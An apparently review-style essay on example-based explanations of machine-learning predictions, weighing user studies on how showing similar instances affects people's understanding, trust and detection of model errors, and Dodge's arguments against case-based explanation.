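How much people like or trust an explanation shows only how persuasive it is. Asking them to predict the model's output comes closest to testing whether the explanation is faithful, since one that misrepresents the model should lead them to predict badly. Whether the officer detects an error also depends on what she knows about lending, because even a perfectly faithful explanation of a wrong prediction won't help her unless she can see what is wrong with it.

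It is easy to mismeasure how well people detect a model's errors. Suppose the model makes ten predictions and eight are right. An officer who accepts all ten makes eight correct decisions. So does an officer who rejects both wrong predictions and two of the right ones. Over-reliance, the share of wrong predictions accepted, is 100% for the first officer and zero for the second. Under-reliance, the share of right predictions rejected, is zero for the first and 25% for the second. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on decisions made with AI, lists 16 studies that measured accuracy, 13 that measured over-reliance and only 8 that measured under-reliance. If a study measures only over-reliance, an explanation that makes people reject every prediction will get the best possible score.

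### Do people like being shown similar instances?

For a long time, few researchers tested their assumption that people find past cases convincing. Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, were surprised at how little research existed on using retrieved cases to explain predictions. According to Nugent and Cunningham (2005), the 2003 study supported the claim that cases are more convincing than rules in some domains. Keane and Kenny later surveyed 1,102 papers on explaining models by example and found fewer than five with adequate user tests.

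In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, an early clinical test, Doyle and Cunningham built a program that advised doctors on patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. The program supported each recommendation with earlier patients, a text that pointed out what was relevant about them, and an estimate of its confidence. The evaluation found that these aids made the program more useful to doctors. But the doctors got all three together, so the benefit may have come from the text or the confidence estimate rather than the earlier patients.

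The LEAFAGE study compared types of explanation. Adhikari and colleagues recruited 114 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the responses of the 86 who passed attention checks. Participants imagined they were buying a house and saw a model's predictions of whether houses in Iowa had a high or low value, based on five features such as living area and year of construction. Each participant judged ten houses with no explanation, ten with a chart of feature importance, ten with tables of similar houses, and ten with both the chart and the tables. The tables contained five similar houses from the predicted class and five from the other class.

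The table below shows the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. It also shows percentages based on the counts for the same study in *Example and Feature importance-based Explanations for Black-box Machine Learning Models* (Adhikari, 2018).

| Explanation | Felt they understood the prediction | Felt more confident | Accepted the prediction | Correctly predicted the model's output for another house |
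|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 3.52 | 87% | 84% |
| Feature importance | 3.92 | 3.68 | 86% | 72% |
| Similar houses | 4.07 | 3.98 | 90% | 88% |
| Both | 4.13 | 3.98 | 87% | 86% |

Participants rated similar houses significantly higher than feature importance or no explanation on these two questions, on whether they had enough information, and on whether the explanation matched their own reasoning. Adding the chart to the similar houses made no significant difference. Some people found the combination overwhelming and ignored half of it. Others disliked the amount of information in the tables, which supports Molnar's warning about rows of numbers.

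The higher ratings did not lead people to accept significantly more predictions. Adhikari had expected similar houses to persuade people more than feature importance would, since lawyers use precedents to justify their positions, but the differences in acceptance could be due to chance (p = 0.083).

The evidence for AIDE consists entirely of people's ratings. Nematov and colleagues showed 33 unpaid volunteers, from master's students to professors, explanations of a correct, a wrong and an ambiguous prediction. In the published counts, 31 agreed that the explanation helped them understand the correct prediction, 26 the wrong one and 24 the ambiguous one. The researchers report that everyone found the contrast between groups of images helpful, but one person gave a neutral answer, which the researchers otherwise counted as disagreement.

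Nematov and colleagues left out a competing method because they worried that volunteers would guess which one the researchers preferred, so the study can't show that AIDE is better than three ordinary neighbours. They also mention the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand a complex system. The LEAFAGE table suggests that this is a real danger, because participants felt that they understood the model better with feature importance than with no explanation, but were worse at predicting what it would do.

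### When the decision is about a person

People seem to like similar instances much less when the model judges a human being. In *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage* (2018), whose results Dodge relies on heavily, Binns and co-workers compared four styles of written explanation for automated decisions, such as those about loans and car insurance. The case-based style described one similar customer. For example, a driver read about Claire, aged 38, who drove 850 miles a month, sometimes broke the speed limit, and had one accident in the following year. The "sensitivity" style stated what change in the person's details would have changed the decision.

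Participants consistently judged the case-based style less appropriate than the sensitivity style, and they thought the process behind it was less fair. In the loan scenario, they also thought the outcome was less deserved. These differences appeared mainly when the same person could compare several styles. An applicant normally receives only one explanation, so the effect on her may be smaller.

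In 2019, Dodge and co-workers repeated the comparison with a real model, using their counts of past defendants with identical features as the case-based style. Participants again judged this style the least fair of the four. Some said it revealed little about how the algorithm reached its conclusion. Others objected that the evidence was too weak. One complained that the defendant "was compared to only 22 other identical individuals" and that barely half of those had reoffended.

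That complaint can be read in favour of the explanation, because the participant noticed that the data hardly supported the prediction, as anyone reviewing the decision should. People might well have rated a style that hid the weak evidence as fairer. The ratings therefore show that the explanation failed to persuade people, but they don't show whether it should have persuaded them.

These neighbours did not depend on the model, so the low ratings may not apply to neighbours from a network's hidden layers. However, a defendant would probably find those even harder to accept.

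### Can people predict the model?

Adhikari and colleagues tested understanding by showing each participant a second house, similar to the first, and asking what the model would predict for it. Participants could answer "high", "low" or "I do not know". The researchers collected 860 answers for each type of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 722 | 89 | 49 |
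| Feature importance | 620 | 173 | 67 |
| Similar houses | 759 | 88 | 13 |
| Both | 736 | 101 | 23 |

Participants gave 37 more correct answers when shown similar houses than when given no explanation. The number of wrong answers was almost identical, so nearly all of the gain came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know. Adhikari compared six pairs of explanation types and therefore required a p-value below 0.0083. The p-value for this pair was 0.012, slightly too high to count as significant.

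Several features of the study make the result hard to interpret. The second house resembled the first, so a participant could often answer correctly by repeating the first prediction. Participants did well even without an explanation, which left little room for improvement, and Adhikari and colleagues suspect that their test was too simple. Everyone saw the same houses with the same explanations, so each type of explanation had its own ten houses, and one set may have been easier than the others. The statistical test treated all 3,440 answers as independent, although each participant gave 40 of them.

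These problems also weaken the most striking finding, that feature importance was worse than no explanation. The finding is still plausible, because participants said they couldn't tell from the chart what value of a feature would change the prediction. The similar houses from the two classes gave them at least a rough idea, since they could see, for example, that the houses with a low predicted value had smaller living areas.

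Another comparison was less favourable to similar instances. In *Evaluating XAI*, Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested rule-based and example-based explanations against no explanation. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but neither type improved their performance on the task. The researchers attribute this to both types giving details about a single decision without the underlying rationale. Sceptics of local explanations make the same objection, and this experiment with users supports it.

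The choice of examples may matter too. *Comparables XAI* (2026) cites a study of visual examples in which typical instances of a class improved understanding and raised trust, while counterfactual ones revealed the model's limitations. A bank that wanted its officers to trust the model might therefore show them only typical borrowers.

### Can people spot the model's errors?

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments in which a total of 349 people judged a neural network's classifications of handwritten digits. Some of them also saw similar training images from a twin system like the ones Kenny and Keane describe. In both experiments, these people judged the network's misclassifications to be more correct than the other participants did.

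*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) extended this work to three studies, in which the network's error rate ranged from 3% to 60%. Participants judged individual classifications and rated their trust in and satisfaction with the system as a whole. The explanations affected only how people perceived errors, while trust depended on how often the network was wrong. In the 2020 experiments, people trusted the network less once its error rate rose above 4%.

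A neighbour could make an error seem reasonable. Suppose someone writes a 4 with its top nearly closed, and the network classifies it as a 9. The twin system returns a training image of a 9 that looks very similar. A person who sees this image correctly learns that the network confused two similar shapes. But the digit is still a 4, and if the person now considers "9" more correct, they have become worse at detecting the error.

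In the experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, both rules and examples seemed to persuade people to follow advice even when it was wrong. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a 2023 stock-trading study by Cau and colleagues. When the AI was wrong but highly confident, people overrelied on it more often with examples than with explanations based on features or rules.

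Chen and colleagues found the opposite in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). They asked people to think aloud while making decisions in two prediction tasks, one of which was predicting a person's income. Feature-based explanations didn't improve the decisions and increased over-reliance on the AI. Decisions were better with example-based explanations, which also helped people and the AI do better together than either did alone.

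Chen and colleagues got some idea of the reason by having participants think aloud. They found that people decide whether to rely on a prediction using three kinds of intuition, which concern the right answer, the features that matter, and the AI's limitations. For example, a loan officer might feel that an applicant is likely to repay, that a recent change of job is unimportant, or that the model was trained on too little data about self-employed people. An explanation helps her catch errors if it gives her a reason to act on one of these intuitions, but one that only justifies the prediction may lead her to dismiss them.

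### Physicians and heartbeats

The most detailed evidence that neighbours can expose errors comes from medicine. Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, studied 11 physicians and 3 final-year medical students. The participants used a neural network to help them classify single heartbeats from electrocardiograms as normal or as one of three irregular types.

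Each participant used three interfaces:

1. The baseline showed the network's prediction, its probability, and the parts of the signal that LIME considered important.
2. The neighbour interface showed the 50 training beats closest to the new one in the network's last hidden layer. A bar chart counted their labels, and the participant could lay their signals over one another to compare them.
3. The last interface added an editor, with which the participant could stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the beat and see how its neighbours changed.

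Suresh and colleagues chose 12 beats for each interface, of which the model classified 8 correctly and 4 wrongly. They recorded how often participants agreed with the model's predictions.

| Interface | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LIME baseline | 64% | 73% |
| Neighbours | 70% | 48% |
| Neighbours and editor | 67% | 50% |

With the baseline, participants accepted wrong predictions at a higher rate than right ones. About 36% of the predictions they accepted were wrong, slightly worse than the 33% expected from accepting predictions at random. With neighbours, about 26% of the accepted predictions were wrong.

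The recordings show how this happened. With the baseline, 7 of the 14 participants leaned towards the right answer and then talked themselves out of it. One of them began to call a beat abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and found features of the signal that could justify that answer. With neighbours, one participant faced a similar conflict when most of the 50 beats were normal and a minority were supraventricular, an irregular type. The participant compared the two groups, noticed that the new beat lacked a small wave that the normal ones had, and correctly decided against the majority.

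All the participants said they gave the prediction less weight when the neighbours' signals varied a lot. They could also distinguish some harmless variation from worrying variation. For example, one type of beat is a fusion of a normal and an irregular beat, so a physician wasn't surprised to find irregular beats among its neighbours.

The study is small, and Suresh and colleagues report no test of statistical significance. Many participants who didn't agree with a wrong prediction hadn't identified the right answer either, but wanted more information about the patient. That is a good outcome in a clinic, where a doctor can order another test, but less useful for somebody who has to decide immediately. The interfaces also differed in their predictions as well as their explanations, because the baseline used the network's own prediction and the other two used the most common label among the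 50 neighbours. No participant worked without an explanation, so the advantage of neighbours may be partly due to an unhelpful baseline.

The editor didn't reduce agreement with wrong predictions any further, but ten participants used it to test ideas about the model. One physician suspected that the model had classified a beat as irregular because it was narrow. The physician stretched the beat and saw its neighbours become mostly normal, which made the physician more confident in the prediction. This is the same kind of check as running the bank's model at a score of 600. The students used the editor less because they often didn't know what to try.

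### Why the studies disagree

In both the digit experiments and the heartbeat study, explanations mattered mainly when the model was wrong, but the effects went in opposite directions. Studies in which the model is nearly always right can't detect either effect. Adhikari removed all houses that sold for between $150,000 and $200,000 so that the model would perform well, and counted accepted predictions without separating right ones from wrong ones. The finding that similar houses didn't change acceptance is therefore little evidence about whether they help people detect errors.

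The effects were probably opposite because the systems differed in whether they let people see neighbours that disagreed with the prediction. The heartbeat interface displayed the labels of all 50 neighbours, so a split was obvious. The twin system for digits compares contributions to the class that the network predicts, so its neighbours tend to agree with the prediction. The 2019 study of defendants also fits this account, because participants saw the share of identical people who had reoffended and used low shares as grounds for objecting.

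If this is right, the same information can make an explanation more useful but less popular. Hanawa and colleagues took the opposite approach in their class test, which rewards a metric for returning neighbours with the predicted label. If a bank chose its metric by that test, its loan officers might be more satisfied with the explanations but miss more of the model's errors.

LEAFAGE always shows five houses from each class, even if the nearest hundred all belong to one class. This helps a user see what separates the classes, but she can't tell whether the prediction is a close call. A count of the labels among the nearest instances would show her this.

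Whether similar instances help also depends on the type of data. A physician can overlay 50 heartbeats and see at a glance whether they match, but could not take in 50 rows of a census table the same way. *Comparables XAI* notes that much of the user research on examples concerns perceptual judgements, in which people rely on intuition. Comparing houses or loan applications feature by feature is more analytical, so results from images may not carry over.

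The studies also used different tasks. People in the digits study rated how correct a classification was, which differs from deciding what to do about a patient. Participants also had different knowledge. A physician can recognise that a neighbour is irrelevant, but an amateur shown similar trading days has little basis for rejecting them when the AI is confident. Nematov and colleagues, citing Hase and Bansal (2020), add that measured understanding depends on the test task and on whether the explanation is interactive. The heartbeat interface was interactive, so it's unclear how much of its benefit a printed list of neighbours would provide.

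Researchers would have to vary these causes one at a time to separate them, which takes many participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) explores using language models in place of human participants. One of its prompts tells a model to pretend to be a participant with some technical knowledge. The prompt includes five random labelled training instances from census data, the AI's prediction for a new person, and the two nearest neighbours as the explanation. Using models this way would make large experiments cheap, but researchers first need to know that the models respond as people do. This is hard to establish for similar instances because studies with people have produced conflicting results.

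### The case against case-based explanation

Dodge rejects case-based explanations partly because of this evidence. He expected some resistance. When he called them "a very bad idea" in an interview, the interviewer, who had always thought them intuitive, was shocked. The Royal Society had also listed them among its suggested strategies in a briefing for policymakers. Dodge gives four arguments against them.

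His first is that people dislike these explanations. He and Binns found this for decisions about people, but participants in the LEAFAGE study preferred similar houses to feature importance on every rating. In the experiment by Binns and co-workers, cases did worse than sensitivity statements, which tell a person what would have changed the decision. The LEAFAGE study compared similar houses with a chart of feature importance, which doesn't tell people that. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general dislike, and whether people like an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them.

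The second argument is that the link between the cases is weak, because the same distance can mean different things in different places and the data omits relevant features. Dodge accepts that distance can work in chess, where the position of the pieces captures the whole situation. An electrocardiogram is more like his other examples, because the experts who labelled each heartbeat had also seen the beats before and after it, which neither the network nor the participants could see. As a result, some neighbours looked the same but had different labels.

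The physicians' reactions partly support Dodge. When neighbours looked very different from the new beat, participants struggled to understand why the model treated them as similar. Only 2.7% of the training data were supraventricular beats, but it didn't occur to participants that the data might contain too few beats of that type until the researchers explained it. But the strange labels led some participants to ask how the data had been labelled, and poor neighbours made them rely less on the model, which was wrong on about 30% of supraventricular beats. A weak link can therefore be informative if people can see that it is weak.

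Dodge's third argument is that similar cases provide too little evidence to judge whether a system is fit for its purpose, because a few examples can't prove a general claim. Dodge compares them to the answer of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". His answer describes banks, but to reveal his reasoning he would have had to say that he wanted the money, and to justify the robberies he would have had to show why they were a good thing to do. In Dodge's view, similar cases also describe the context of a decision without revealing how the model made it.

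He is right if the purpose is to certify a model or to justify a decision to the person affected. Similar defendants, however many, don't show that a prediction of reoffending is fair. But weaker evidence can be enough for a physician who only has to decide whether to trust a prediction about a doubtful heartbeat or order another test. In the LEAFAGE study, people also predicted the model less well with feature importance than with similar houses, even though feature importance describes what the model uses. This suggests that an explanation with more information about the model's rule isn't always more informative to its readers. Neither study tested sensitivity statements, Dodge's most promising alternative, so his argument may still hold when similar instances are compared with those.

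The last argument against the method is that it requires access to the training data and can violate people's privacy. None of the user studies resolves this objection, because their results depend on people seeing the data.

Artificial instances could avoid the problem, and *Comparables XAI* offers some evidence of how people would respond to them. Its method connects a real example to the instance in question through a series of counterfactual instances, so that people can follow the differences. This supplies something like the revising step that Dodge finds missing from case-based explanations. Users were willing to consider hypothetical instances that were closer to their own case than the real examples were, but they trusted the hypothetical instances somewhat less than the real ones.
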